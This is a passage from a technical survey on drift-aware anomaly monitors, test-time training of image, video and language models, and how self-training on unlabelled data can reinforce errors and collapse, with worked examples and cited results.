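A monitor that adapts quickly can also get worse at predicting inputs from the original conditions. After three months of winter images, it might raise an alarm on the first clear day of spring, even though the deployed model was trained on clear days. Fast adaptation also makes the monitor more sensitive to a single bad window, such as a day with mud on the lens.

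One remedy is to mix old data with new. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a detector that retrains on 60% new and 40% old data when a human operator tells it to. Its F1 score was 0.69 before a software update in the vehicles and fell to 0.52 afterwards, because the new data caused false alarms. Retraining raised the score to 0.65 on the new data and kept it at 0.69 on the old. All of the paper's drift detectors detected the change about ten minutes after the update. The change was abrupt and had a known cause, so the result doesn't show how the detector would handle slow drift.

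Another remedy is to store several descriptions of normal data. The detector in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) can add normal patterns, switch them off when they no longer occur, and reactivate them if they return. This helps it recognise old conditions and makes it less likely to accept a recurring anomaly as normal. It decides whether an unseen pattern is an anomaly or the start of a real drift by how often the pattern occurs within a short period, so a fault that occurs often enough could still be accepted as a new normal pattern.

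*Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* presents a method in which several variational autoencoders keep learning from recent unlabelled records, each over a window of a different length, and vote on whether a record is an anomaly. A group of drift detectors votes separately on whether the data have changed, by comparing losses in a reference window with those in a recent one. If enough detectors find a change, the method updates the autoencoders and restarts the windows. The paper reports that the method outperforms competing methods on real and synthetic data. However, the autoencoders' regular updates also lower the losses that the drift detectors compare, so a slow enough drift might go unnoticed.

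The same paper describes an older method, the Streaming Autoencoder, which waits for later records before deciding whether unusual ones are anomalies or signs of drift. Waiting gives it more evidence but delays the alarm.

*Catching Every Ripple* (2026) presents DyMETER, a detector that adjusts both its scoring and its alarm threshold while it runs. The paper argues that a fixed threshold fails under drift because the same score can be normal in one period and anomalous in another. For an operator monitoring a fixed model, a moving threshold has the same drawback as a moving estimate. It can make the alarm more tolerant of new inputs even though the deployed model handles them no better.

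Engineers can also use the flagged inputs to improve the deployed system. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a monitor on a test vehicle checks whether the sensor data resemble the data that trained the car's perception model. If they don't, the car falls back on a simpler perception system without AI and records the data for retraining. After retraining the perception model, engineers need to check that the monitor still suits it.

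### A better driving model and a less effective monitor

An unchanged monitor can become less effective if the model it watches starts making different mistakes. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, showed this in the CARLA driving simulator. They trained a network to drive and saved five versions of it, C1 to C5, as training progressed. The safety monitor, which stayed the same throughout, used no machine learning. It detected obstacles with a laser scanner and braked if a crash seemed close.

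They tested each version on 2,400 trips with different routes, traffic and random events. They let the car drive without the monitor and recorded what happened. If it crashed, they replayed the trip and allowed the monitor to brake during the last two seconds. The monitor's coverage is the share of these crashes that it prevented:

crashes per km with monitor = crashes per km without monitor × (1 − coverage)

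The table compares C2 with C5, which had more training.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, C2 → C5 | Coverage, C2 → C5 | Crashes per km with monitor, C2 → C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice as many pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

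C5 drove more safely than C2 in all four kinds of traffic, but with the monitor added, C5 crashed more often than C2. The driving network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could prevent, so a larger share of the remaining crashes were too difficult for the monitor. Averaged over the four kinds of traffic, the crash rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 per kilometre for C2 to 0.174 for C5. An engineer who assumed coverage had stayed the same would have predicted a fall to 0.107.

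Training did not always make the whole car less safe, since with the monitor, both C2 and C5 crashed less often than C1, the least trained version. The simulated car was far more dangerous than a real product, and the monitor's braking could not cause accidents in the experiment. Terrosi and colleagues therefore do not expect their figures to apply to real vehicles. They present the figures as proof that the effect can occur, and conclude that engineers must test the driving model and its monitor together after every change to the model.

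## When learning to predict inputs improves the model's task

Retraining a copy of the model doesn't change the answers users get. Engineers can also let the retrained network give the answers, hoping that learning to predict foggy images will help it classify them better. They can put the whole copy into service, or retrain only a part that the deployed model shares with the input predictor. This is test-time training, in which a model updates its weights on the inputs it is about to process, using a task whose correct answers come from the inputs themselves. It helps only if the updates that improve the input predictions also make the answers more accurate.

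### A shared encoder with two heads

Most later work follows a design that Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. Their network is shaped like a Y. The stem is an encoder. One branch, the task head, classifies the image from the encoder's features, and the other uses the same features for a task that needs no human labels. In the original paper this second task was rotation prediction, which Deng and colleagues later used to estimate accuracy. Other researchers have since replaced the rotation head with a decoder that reconstructs the image. The procedure is the same for both:

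1. Before release, train the encoder and both heads together on labelled images, minimising the sum of the two losses.
2. When a new image arrives, take one or more gradient steps on the label-free loss for that image. These steps change the encoder.
3. Classify the image with the updated encoder and the original task head.
4. Restore the encoder's original weights, or keep the new ones for the next image.

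Sun and colleagues tested both options from step 4. One version took ten gradient steps per image and then reset the weights, and the other took a single step and kept the updated weights. They used images with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, including noise, blur and fog, each at five strengths. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the version with resets always did better than the same network without updates. The version that kept its updates often did much better still, and never raised the error rate by more than 0.2%.

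The gain was smaller on a natural shift. On the 2,000 photographs of CIFAR-10.1, updating with resets cut the error rate from 16.7% to 15.9%, or about 16 fewer errors. The same network had an error rate of 8.1% on the original CIFAR-10 test images, so the updates recovered only about a tenth of the lost accuracy.

The second task must also require some understanding of the picture. In one set of video frames, updating the model did not improve its accuracy on aeroplanes. Sun and colleagues found that most of these frames had black margins on two sides, so the model could predict the rotation without recognising the aeroplane.

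### The gradient condition

A short calculation shows when an update helps. Write T(θ) for the task loss on an input with its correct label, and R(θ) for the reconstruction loss on the same input, where θ stands for the encoder's weights. One reconstruction step of size r gives new weights:

θ′ = θ − r ∇R(θ)

For a small step, the change in T is roughly its slope multiplied by the movement in the weights:

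T(θ′) ≈ T(θ) − r ∇T(θ) · ∇R(θ)

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. The step lowers the task loss if the inner product is positive and raises it if the inner product is negative. Suppose the encoder has only two weights, the reconstruction gradient is (1, 0) and r is 0.1.

| Task gradient | Inner product | Change in task loss | Change in reconstruction loss |
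|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.1 |
| (−0.5, 1) | −0.5 | +0.05 | −0.1 |

The reconstruction loss falls by the same amount in both cases, so an operator who watches only that loss cannot tell whether the update helped or hurt.

A step in a good direction can also be too long. If the slope of T changes by at most β per unit of movement, then:

T(θ′) ≤ T(θ) − r ∇T · ∇R + (β/2) r² ‖∇R‖²

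With β = 4, a step of 0.1 in the first row of the table lowers the task loss by at least 0.03, but for a step of 0.3 the bound allows the loss to rise by up to 0.03. Sun and colleagues prove a similar result for smooth, convex losses. The losses of deep networks are not convex, so they also needed experiments.

They examined a small linear network to see what makes the inner product positive. Its encoder turns an input x into features, the task head weights those features by v, and the second head weights them by w. If e_T and e_R are the errors of the two heads (the correct value minus the prediction), then:

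∇T · ∇R = e_T e_R (v · w) ‖x‖²

The product is positive when the two heads use the features in similar ways and both predictions miss in the same direction. The error e_T depends on the correct label, so nobody can calculate the product for an unlabelled input. For example, suppose a reconstruction step makes a classifier give more probability to "lorry" and less to "car". The task loss falls if the vehicle is a lorry and rises if it is a car.

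Engineers can calculate the inner product on labelled images from before release, but a shift may change its sign. Sun and colleagues could calculate it on their corrupted images because they had labels for all of them. Across 75 test sets, one for each corruption and strength, the correlation between the average inner product and the improvement in accuracy was 0.93 with resets and 0.89 without. The condition predicted the gains well in a deep network, at least for artificial corruptions.

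### Reconstructing masked images

In *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders*, Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues (2022) replaced rotation prediction with masked prediction. They started with an encoder and decoder already trained to fill in hidden patches of ImageNet photographs, and kept the encoder frozen while they trained a new head to classify photographs from its features. For each test image, the software takes 20 gradient steps on the reconstruction loss. Each step uses 128 copies of the image, with a different 75% of the patches hidden in each copy. The network then classifies the complete image, and its original weights are restored so that a bad update affects only one answer.

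The table gives accuracy on ImageNet photographs at the strongest level of corruption. The updates start from the first fixed network. In the second, the encoder was also trained to classify.

| Corruption | Fixed, encoder frozen in training | Fixed, encoder trained to classify | Updated on each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 38.6% | 36.4% | 44.7% |
| Elastic distortion | 31.6% | 32.4% | 50.7% |
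| Changed contrast | 6.4% | 7.8% | 9.8% |
| Changed brightness | 68.3% | 67.5% | 69.1% |
| Average of all 15 | 32.1% | 34.4% | 43.3% |

Updating improved accuracy on all 15 corruptions, by an average of 11 percentage points over the network it started from and 9 over the better fixed network. Updating also helped with animals such as frogs and lizards, which photographers often take from above. Rotation prediction had lowered accuracy on these classes, because a frog seen from above looks equally natural at any angle.

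The network that performed better when fixed was a poor starting point for updates. Gandelsman and colleagues explain that its encoder had specialised in recognition, and that reconstruction steps then removed features the task head relied on. *Test-Time Training Can Close the Natural Distribution Shift Performance Gap*, a 2022 paper on recovering images from incomplete measurements, similarly reports that a model trained without the self-supervised loss gained little or nothing from updates at test time. Engineers are therefore unlikely to get these gains by adding a decoder to an ordinary classifier after release, and have to prepare the model for test-time training beforehand.

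The number of training steps also affects accuracy. Too many steps reduced accuracy with AdamW, a common method for choosing the size of each weight change, but with plain gradient descent accuracy was still rising after 20 steps. Gandelsman and colleagues chose plain gradient descent because an operator without labels would not know when to stop. In the image-recovery work, the model fitted the incomplete measurements too closely unless the researchers stopped early. They decided when to stop by holding back some of the measurements and checking the model's error on those. This worked because the held-back measurements directly tested the model's actual task of recovering the image, a kind of test that a classifier lacks without labels.

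### When updates reduce accuracy

In *MT3* (2021), a network learned to classify images and, as a second task, to produce matching features for altered versions of the same image. Joint training was not enough to make the two tasks compatible. One gradient step on the second task lowered average accuracy on corrupted images by 0.5%, and ten steps lowered it further.

The paper's remedy is to rehearse the update during training. According to *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, a survey by Xiao and Snoek (2024), the network learns to do well on its main task after a step on the second one. In the notation above, training minimises the task loss at the updated weights:

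T(θ − r ∇R(θ)) ≈ T(θ) − r ∇T · ∇R

This directly rewards a positive inner product, which is possible because the training images have labels. It does not guarantee that the product stays positive on shifted inputs.

In *TTT++*, Liu, Kothari and colleagues found that test-time training can reduce accuracy when the shift is severe. To prevent this, they store summary statistics of the encoder's features, such as their averages, before release. During deployment, the update also has to keep the statistics of the new features close to the stored ones. This limits how much the second task can change the encoder's features from those the task head can use, and it doesn't require the original training data during deployment.

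Matching features to those seen in training could cause errors under label shift. If a new cycle lane makes bicycles much more common, the average features should change, and forcing them back to the training average could make the model mistake some bicycles for other vehicles. Xiao and Snoek note that the large majority of test-time adaptation methods are designed for covariate shift.

### Video and how much of the past to keep

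Resetting the weights after every image discards what the network has just learned, which is wasteful when the next image is similar. Mirza, Shin and colleagues (2022) tested *MATE*, which classifies objects from three-dimensional scans, with and without resets. They report significant gains even when the network updated on only one scan in a hundred.

In *Test-Time Training on Video Streams*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied masked reconstruction to video. They trained networks on still photographs, then had them segment each video frame before seeing the next. For each frame, they took one gradient step on images drawn from the latest 16 frames (1.6 seconds), with 80% of the patches hidden, and carried the updated weights over to the next frame.

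The table compares this method with alternatives on three videos, each about five minutes long and filmed by someone walking around, and on a set of driving videos. Scores are average precision for the walking videos and mIoU for the driving videos. Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the network finds and outlines individual objects.

| Method | Walking videos | Driving, validation | Driving, test |
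|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed network | 16.7 | 53.8 | 52.5 |
| Update on each frame, then reset | 35.4 | 53.6 | 52.5 |
| Keep weights, train on current frame | 36.1 | 54.3 | 54.4 |
| Keep weights, train on latest 16 frames | 37.6 | 55.4 | 54.3 |
| Train on the whole video first | 33.6 | 53.2 | 51.2 |

Most of the gain on the walking videos came from updating on each frame, and memory of earlier frames added only about two points. On the driving videos, updating helped only when the network kept its weights, and then by less than two points. Training on the whole video first did worse than training on recent frames, even though Wang and colleagues gave it an unfair advantage by using the labels to choose when to stop.

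They explain the best amount of memory by a trade-off. A longer window averages out random variation in the reconstruction gradients, but includes older frames that are less relevant to the current one. For a window of k frames, their upper bound on the excess task loss is:

(1/2α) (k²β²η² + σ²/k)

Here η is the largest change from one frame to the next, and β is how strongly the task gradient responds to a change in the image. The variance σ² measures how much the reconstruction gradient differs at random from the task gradient, and α measures how sharply the task loss curves around its minimum. Setting the slope with respect to k to zero gives the best window:

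k = (σ² / 2β²η²)^(1/3)

If the scene starts to change twice as fast, the best window shrinks by a factor of about 1.6, for instance from 16 frames to 10. The theorem assumes that the reconstruction gradient equals the task gradient on average, so it is useful for choosing a window but does not show that updates will improve accuracy.

Memory helps only if the next input resembles recent ones. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the frames of each driving video, their method did worse than the fixed network on the validation set. Sun and colleagues' network could learn from shuffled images because every image in a test set had the same corruption. A service that classifies photographs from unrelated users may have neither similar consecutive inputs nor a corruption common to all of them.

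### Predicting the next frame of long videos

A method that helps for five minutes may not help for hours, because errors can build up in the weights. In *Forget, Anticipate and Adapt*, Modi, Noel and colleagues (2026) tested a network on videos of city walks lasting up to three hours. The network predicts the next frame instead of reconstructing hidden patches of the current one. The software compares the prediction with the actual frame and checks whether the scene resembles those it has already adapted to. It combines the two results into a surprise score and updates the network only when the score is at least one standard deviation above its recent average.

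The software also limits how long an update can influence the network. When a frame leaves the memory window, another training step pushes the encoder to produce the features it gave for that frame before adapting to it. Performance improved as the memory grew to about 50 frames, then declined as it grew further.

On the same three walking videos, Modi and colleagues' method scored 45.1, compared with 37.6 for Wang and colleagues' method. On the long city walks, the scores were 36.7 and 31.4. Modi and colleagues report that the older method deteriorated after about 50 minutes, while theirs stayed stable for three hours.

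The comparison is not entirely even. The new method uses the next frame when it decides whether to update, whereas Wang and colleagues required an answer before that frame arrived. Modi and colleagues also report a processing time of 0.7 seconds per frame for their method and 1.8 seconds for the fixed network, which does no training, so the two times probably come from different set-ups. Modi and colleagues describe the older method as resetting its weights, but Wang and colleagues carried the weights forward, so it is unclear which version was tested on the long videos.

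### Language models

Dynamic evaluation is an older form of test-time training for language models. The model predicts a segment of text, takes a gradient step on its loss for that segment, and uses the new weights to predict the next segment. *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (2017) reports large improvements in predicting both characters and words. The method exploits patterns that recur in a text. For example, an unusual name is more likely to appear once it has already appeared. *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019) applied the method to Transformers, the type of network used in current language models.

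In dynamic evaluation, predicting the input is the model's whole task. The gradient condition then compares the gradient from one segment with the gradient from the next, and the two are likely to agree if the text continues in the same style. The next segment also provides the correct answers, so an operator can measure whether the updates are helping. A model that answers questions is harder to check, because users supply the questions but not the correct answers.

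Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this harder case in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*. Their method, TLM, trains a model to predict users' questions in order to improve its answers. They derived the same gradient condition as Sun and colleagues and checked it on Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model, using 400 batches of 50 questions with known answers. The inner product was zero or positive in 98.75% of the batches. However, a batch can have a positive product even if the step makes some of its answers worse, and the questions came from the same collection as those in the main experiments. An operator would not have the answers needed to repeat the check on live questions.

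TLM trains only on questions that the model predicts poorly, as measured by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. It leaves out questions with a perplexity of e³ (about 20) or less and weights the rest in proportion to their perplexity. Hu and colleagues found that training on very predictable questions could make the answers worse.

To limit forgetting, TLM uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

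W′ = W + BA

For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, B might be 4,096 by 8 and A might be 8 by 4,096. Training then adjusts about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so the model's answers are unchanged until training begins. Hu and colleagues trained models on specialist questions, then tested them on school mathematics problems. Models trained with LoRA kept more of their ability to solve these problems than models trained by updating all the weights.

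They tested TLM in two ways. In the first, the model trained on all the test questions before answering any of them. In the second, which is closer to live use, it answered questions as they arrived and updated its weights after every 100. The table gives scores for Llama 3 8B, which run from 0 to 1 and measure how much of an answer's wording matches a reference answer.

| Subject | Fixed model | Trained on all questions first | Updated every 100 questions |
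|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.245 | 0.321 | 0.279 |
| Agriculture | 0.083 | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Medicine | 0.127 | 0.237 | 0.134 |
| Finance | 0.233 | 0.324 | 0.246 |

Both versions improved every score, but the live version gained much less in three of the four subjects. In medicine its gain was only 0.007. These scores don't measure correctness directly, because a model can score higher by matching the style or length of the reference answers. Hu and colleagues claim an improvement of at least 20% on specialist subjects, but their results for Llama 2 13B in finance show a rise of only 16%.

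The mathematics results are better evidence of accuracy, because a problem counts as solved only if the final answer is exactly right. On a standard set of school problems, training on all the questions beforehand raised the share solved from 76.1% to 80.7% for Llama 3 8B and from 77.6% to 91.0% for the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Two other models gained about half a percentage point.

*Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) also uses LoRA, but builds a small training set from each query instead of learning to predict the query itself. It describes updating all the weights at test time as compute-intensive and unstable when there are only a few examples.

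### Released models

These results come from research benchmarks rather than services in everyday use. *In-Cell Learning*, a 2026 technical report by Liu, Lu and colleagues, describes released language models as frozen. One reason they are frozen is that test reports and certificates refer to a particular file of weights, and ordinary retraining produces a different file.

Liu and colleagues propose a way to update a model while keeping the released file recoverable. Many released models store each weight as one of 16 values, so a range of numbers rounds to each stored value. The method changes each weight only within its range, so rounding the updated weights gives back the original file. Operators can also store the update separately and remove it later. The updated model still behaves differently from the original, and they do not claim that earlier tests remain valid for it.

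Their method learns from documents that an operator supplies, not from users' inputs, but one of their experiments shows that a falling training loss does not guarantee a large gain in accuracy. They taught a model about eight Python libraries, one at a time. Accuracy rose by about 10.7 percentage points on libraries that were largely unfamiliar to the model, but by only 2.7 points on the most familiar one, although the training loss fell normally in both cases.

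## How training on unlabelled data reinforces errors

A model that trains on unlabelled inputs can get steadily worse even as its training loss falls. The risk is greatest when the model's own answers influence what it learns, because a wrong answer in one update can make the model more likely to repeat the mistake in the next.

### Where the model's answers enter training

Unlike some other kinds of training, input prediction does not use the model's answers. When a network learns to rebuild a foggy picture of a lorry, the loss compares its copy with the foggy picture, so the loss is the same whether the classifier called the vehicle a lorry or a car. The update does not directly reinforce the classifier's mistake, but it may still harm a classifier that shares the encoder if the gradients of the two tasks conflict.

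| Training | What the model's answers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input prediction | Nothing | A network rebuilds camera images |
| Pseudo-labels | Serve as the correct answers | A classifier calls a foggy lorry a car, then trains on the picture with the label "car" |
| Entropy minimisation | Set the direction of the update | A classifier that is 60% sure of "car" trains to be surer |
| Selection by confidence | Decide which inputs to train on | The driving monitor retrains on scenes in which the driving network was confident |
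| Recycled outputs | Become later inputs | A language model trains on web pages that contain its own earlier text |

The effect in the last row can also occur in input prediction, so a language model's replica should not train on the deployed model's replies. Some feedback may remain, since users can paste those replies into their messages.

### A better fit to the inputs and a worse classifier

Accuracy can fall even when a model's answers don't feed back into its training. Cozman et al. (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models*, show mathematically that unlabelled data can raise a classifier's error in situations where more labelled data would lower it. They studied models that describe each class by its own probability distribution and treat the inputs as a mixture of these distributions. The error can rise when the model is misspecified, meaning its assumptions about the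 data are wrong.

For example, suppose software reduces each road-camera image to two numbers, the size of the vehicle and the brightness of the scene. Cars have size −1 and lorries +1. Daytime images have brightness +3 and night images −3. The four combinations are equally common. The classifier wrongly assumes that each class has a single typical image, and it assigns every image to the class whose typical image is nearer.

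| Data used for fitting | Typical images (size, brightness) | Average squared distance to the nearer one | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images | (−1, 0) and (1, 0) | 9 | 100% |
| Unlabelled images | (0, −3) and (0, 3) | 1 | 50% |

Day and night pictures differ more than pictures of cars and lorries do, so the second fit describes the inputs much better. But it sorts the pictures by time of day, which is unrelated to the type of vehicle. A model with two typical images per class could describe all four combinations of vehicle and time of day exactly and still separate cars from lorries.

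Cozman et al. attribute the damage to bias, which is error that remains however much data the model receives. Another million unlabelled pictures would not help the classifier in the table. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data*, a 2021 paper on a related class of models, calculates how a model's wrong assumptions change the relative value of labelled and unlabelled data. Neural networks are far more flexible than the classifier in the example, but a network with a narrow code also has to discard some differences between images, and it may discard the ones needed for classification.

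### Pseudo-labels after a sudden shift

The result of training on pseudo-labels can depend on how suddenly the inputs shift. Suppose a classifier reduces each image to a single score. All cars score 0 and all lorries score 2, and the two are equally common. The classifier stores the average score of each class and picks the class with the nearer average, so its boundary is at 1.

Then a change in the light adds 1.2 to every score. Cars now score 1.2 and lorries 3.2, both above the boundary, so the classifier labels every picture a lorry. When it retrains on these pseudo-labels, the average for lorries becomes (1.2 + 3.2) / 2 = 2.2. No picture has the label "car", so the average for cars stays at 0 and the boundary moves only to 1.1. The classifier still gets every car wrong, so half its answers are wrong. Retraining again changes nothing, because the pseudo-labels stay the same.

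If the light changes in three steps of 0.4 and the classifier retrains after each one, it makes no mistakes.

| Change in the light | Cars | Lorries | Boundary before retraining | Boundary after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump of 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| First step of 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Second step of 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Third step of 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

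Each step has to be smaller than 1, the distance from the cars to the boundary. The classifier could therefore miss one update without harm, but missing two in a row would make the next step 1.2, which is too large.

The final inputs are identical in both cases, so a replica could rebuild them equally well, and its error would not show which classifier had failed.

### How fast the errors can grow

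In gradual self-training, the current model labels a new batch of data, a new model trains on these pseudo-labels, and the process repeats on the next batch. Real classes overlap, so some pseudo-labels are wrong from the start. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) prove a limit on how fast the resulting errors can grow.

They use a measure called the ramp loss. It is 0 for an input on the correct side of the boundary by at least a chosen margin γ, and 1 for an input on the wrong side. Correct inputs closer to the boundary get a value in between. Suppose no example of either class moves by more than ρ in one step, where ρ is smaller than γ. With unlimited unlabelled data, the loss after T steps is then at most:

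loss_T ≤ β^(T+1) × loss_0, where β = 2 / (1 − ρ/γ)

In the example with cars and lorries, γ is 1 and the loss starts at 0, so it stays at 0. If the loss started at 0.1% instead, steps of 0.4 would give β = 3.33. The bound would be about 12% after three steps and would exceed 100% after five, making it useless.

The bound is pessimistic for many shifts, but no general guarantee can avoid exponential growth. Kumar and colleagues construct a sequence of small shifts in which the loss can double every two steps, even with unlimited data. A loss of 0.1% could reach 50% after 20 steps.

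The bound also requires that some linear classifier of the chosen kind separates the classes well at every step, and that the proportions of the classes stay the same. A new cycle lane that made bicycles more common would break the second condition. An operator also cannot check how far each class has moved, because unlabelled inputs look the same if two classes swap places.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on American high-school portraits labelled by gender. They trained a network on 2,000 labelled portraits from 1905 to 1935 and tested it on 2,000 from 1969 to 1973. Its accuracy was 98% on new portraits from the early period and 75% on the later ones. Training on pseudo-labels for the later portraits alone raised this to 77%. Training gradually on 14,000 unlabelled portraits from the years between raised it to 84%.

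The improvement depended on regularisation, which discourages large or complicated weights. Without it, the gradual method reached only 77% accuracy on the portraits, and its accuracy on a set of slowly rotating digits fell from 88% to 46%. A network's predictions already match the pseudo-labels it has just produced, so without regularisation, training can fit those labels more closely by making the network more confident without moving its decision boundary.

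The definition of a small step also matters in practice. Fog that slowly thickens on every image is a gradual shift under this definition, but a growing share of pictures from a new, foggy location is not, because each new picture is already far from the old ones. Gradual self-training did not help in an experiment with the second kind of shift. *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, a 2023 paper, proves a much better bound under weaker assumptions, but the bound still depends on the distances between successive distributions.

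### Training on the model's own confidence

*Tent* (2020) describes a method that trains a classifier to be more confident in its answers by minimising the entropy of its predicted probabilities, H = −Σ p_c ln p_c, where p_c is the probability of class c. If a classifier gives a blurred shape a 60% probability of being a bicycle and 40% of being a motorcycle, the entropy is 0.673. Moving the probabilities to 80% and 20% lowers it to 0.500. This improves the prediction if the shape is a bicycle. If it is a motorcycle, the classifier has become more confident in a wrong answer, and its cross-entropy loss on the true label rises from 0.92 to 1.61.

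The method can still raise overall accuracy, because models tend to be right more often when they are confident. The paper argues that entropy minimisation does not need the training limits that keep other label-free tasks from interfering with the main task. Later tests on long streams contradicted this.

A wrong answer also becomes harder to undo as confidence rises. Wang, Webster-Ford and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation*, show this for two classes. If the model gives one class probability p, and z = ln [p / (1 − p)] is the corresponding score, then:

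dH/dz = −z p (1 − p)

The table compares the size of this gradient with that of the gradient the true label would produce, for a model that assigns more probability to the wrong class than to the correct one.

| Probability of the wrong class | Gradient from entropy | Gradient from the true label |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.097 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.198 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.045 | 0.99 |
| 99.99% | 0.001 | 1.00 |

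When a model favours the wrong label for an input, training on the true label would lower the wrong label's probability, whereas entropy minimisation raises it. Once the model is almost certain, minimising entropy on that input hardly changes the model. It can then correct the mistake only through weight changes caused by other inputs.

Those shared weights can also spread an error. Wang and colleagues considered a network that labels each pixel as background or as part of an object. In their simplified model, every pixel starts with the same confidence, at most about 68%, and each update adds the same amount to all the pixel scores. They prove that if the network initially labels more pixels as background than as object, entropy minimisation eventually makes it label the whole picture as background. Background and object pixels push the shared amount in opposite directions, so the larger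 group determines the direction of each update.

Real updates do not move every pixel equally, so the theorem shows only how such a failure can happen. In the experiments on skin lesions, one form of entropy minimisation reduced the Dice score, which measures overlap on a scale of 0 to 1, from 0.486 to 0.427. With another form, which changed only the text description of the object, the score was 0.006. The first form improved results on everyday photographs, where object and background were more evenly balanced.

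### Tests on long streams

Early studies of these methods adapted a model to one kind of corruption at a time and restored its original weights before the next. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a model keeps adapting. They applied two distortions at once to ImageNet photographs, gradually weakening one and strengthening the other, as when fog turns to rain. Each run had 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the standard continuous test. They chose the strengths so that a fixed network's accuracy stayed near 34%, 17% or 2% throughout each run.

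The table gives average accuracy for a widely used image network, ResNet-50, over nine runs at each level.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed network | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New feature averages for each batch, no training | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
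| Entropy minimisation with regular resets | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

CoTTA trains on pseudo-labels and continually resets a few weights to their original values. ETA applies entropy minimisation only to images on which the model is confident and which differ from those it has recently seen. EATA does the same but also penalises movement away from the original weights. Press and colleagues define collapse as accuracy falling below that of the fixed network. By this definition, every earlier method that trained weights collapsed except EATA. EATA also collapsed in a test with a different type of network, where its accuracy was 38.5%, compared with 42.0% for the fixed network.

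Some of these failures would not have appeared in a shorter test. On the standard continuous test, ETA averaged 43.8% accuracy and CoTTA 34.0%, both far above the fixed network's 18.0%.

The method in the second row of the table recalculates, for each batch, the average and spread that ResNet-50 uses to rescale its features. It trains no weights and uses no predictions, and it beat the fixed network at every level. This is consistent with the idea that feedback through the predictions caused the collapses, but it doesn't prove it, because the method also starts afresh with every batch, which prevents errors from building up.

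*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports similar failures in newer methods, and on shifts other than artificial corruption. These methods use two copies of the model, a student and a teacher. The student trains on the teacher's pseudo-labels, and the teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. The averaging is meant to keep the pseudo-labels stable, but if the student's mistakes persist, the teacher still learns them.

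### Early gains and late failure

Entropy minimisation often improves accuracy before reducing it. To find out why, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, applied Tent to distorted ImageNet photographs for 50,000 steps. They tracked how tightly the images' internal features clustered, and how far those clusters lay from each class's average features in ordinary photographs.

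The clusters became tighter in more than 98% of cases, whether accuracy was rising or falling. Early on, they stayed close to the class averages, so the model's last layer could still classify them correctly. Later they moved away, and accuracy fell. In this later phase, the change in their distance from the averages had a correlation of −0.79 with the change in accuracy.

One experiment suggests that the method does more than strengthen answers that are already correct. Press and colleagues removed every photograph that the network had initially classified correctly, 45% of the set, and trained on the rest. Accuracy on separate photographs still rose by 10.5%, compared with 12.4% when they kept all the photographs. Even when they removed every photograph whose correct class was among the network's ten most likely answers, accuracy rose by 7.9%.

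Making the network more confident in a wrong answer immediately makes that prediction worse, but the update also changes features that the network uses for other images. If the new features separate the classes better, the network can become more accurate even though every training answer was wrong. Continued training is still risky, because the clusters keep tightening after they have started to move away from the class averages.

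Press and colleagues also used an adapting copy to estimate accuracy without labels. They trained the copy for 1,000 steps and counted how many of 1,000 images it then classified differently, giving more weight to images the model had classified confidently. They converted this count into an accuracy estimate using a curve fitted on labelled photographs. Across 23 datasets, the estimates were off by 5.75 percentage points on average, compared with about 8.2 for the next best method. The curve assumes that the link between changed answers and accuracy holds for the new shift, so this method would also miss the scooter rule.

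### Classes that disappear

A camera operates in conditions that recur, such as night and rain. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) simulated this by running an adaptive method, RoTTA, on the same set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images 20 times. RoTTA did well on the first few passes, but its error then rose steadily and exceeded that of the model without adaptation, even though the images were the same on every pass.

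Hoang and colleagues define collapse by the classes that a model predicts. A model has collapsed when the probability that it predicts some class falls to zero although that class still occurs. They analysed the process in a classifier much like the one in the example with cars and lorries, but with scores that vary around each average. The stored average for each class moves a fraction α of the way towards the average of the inputs that receive its label:

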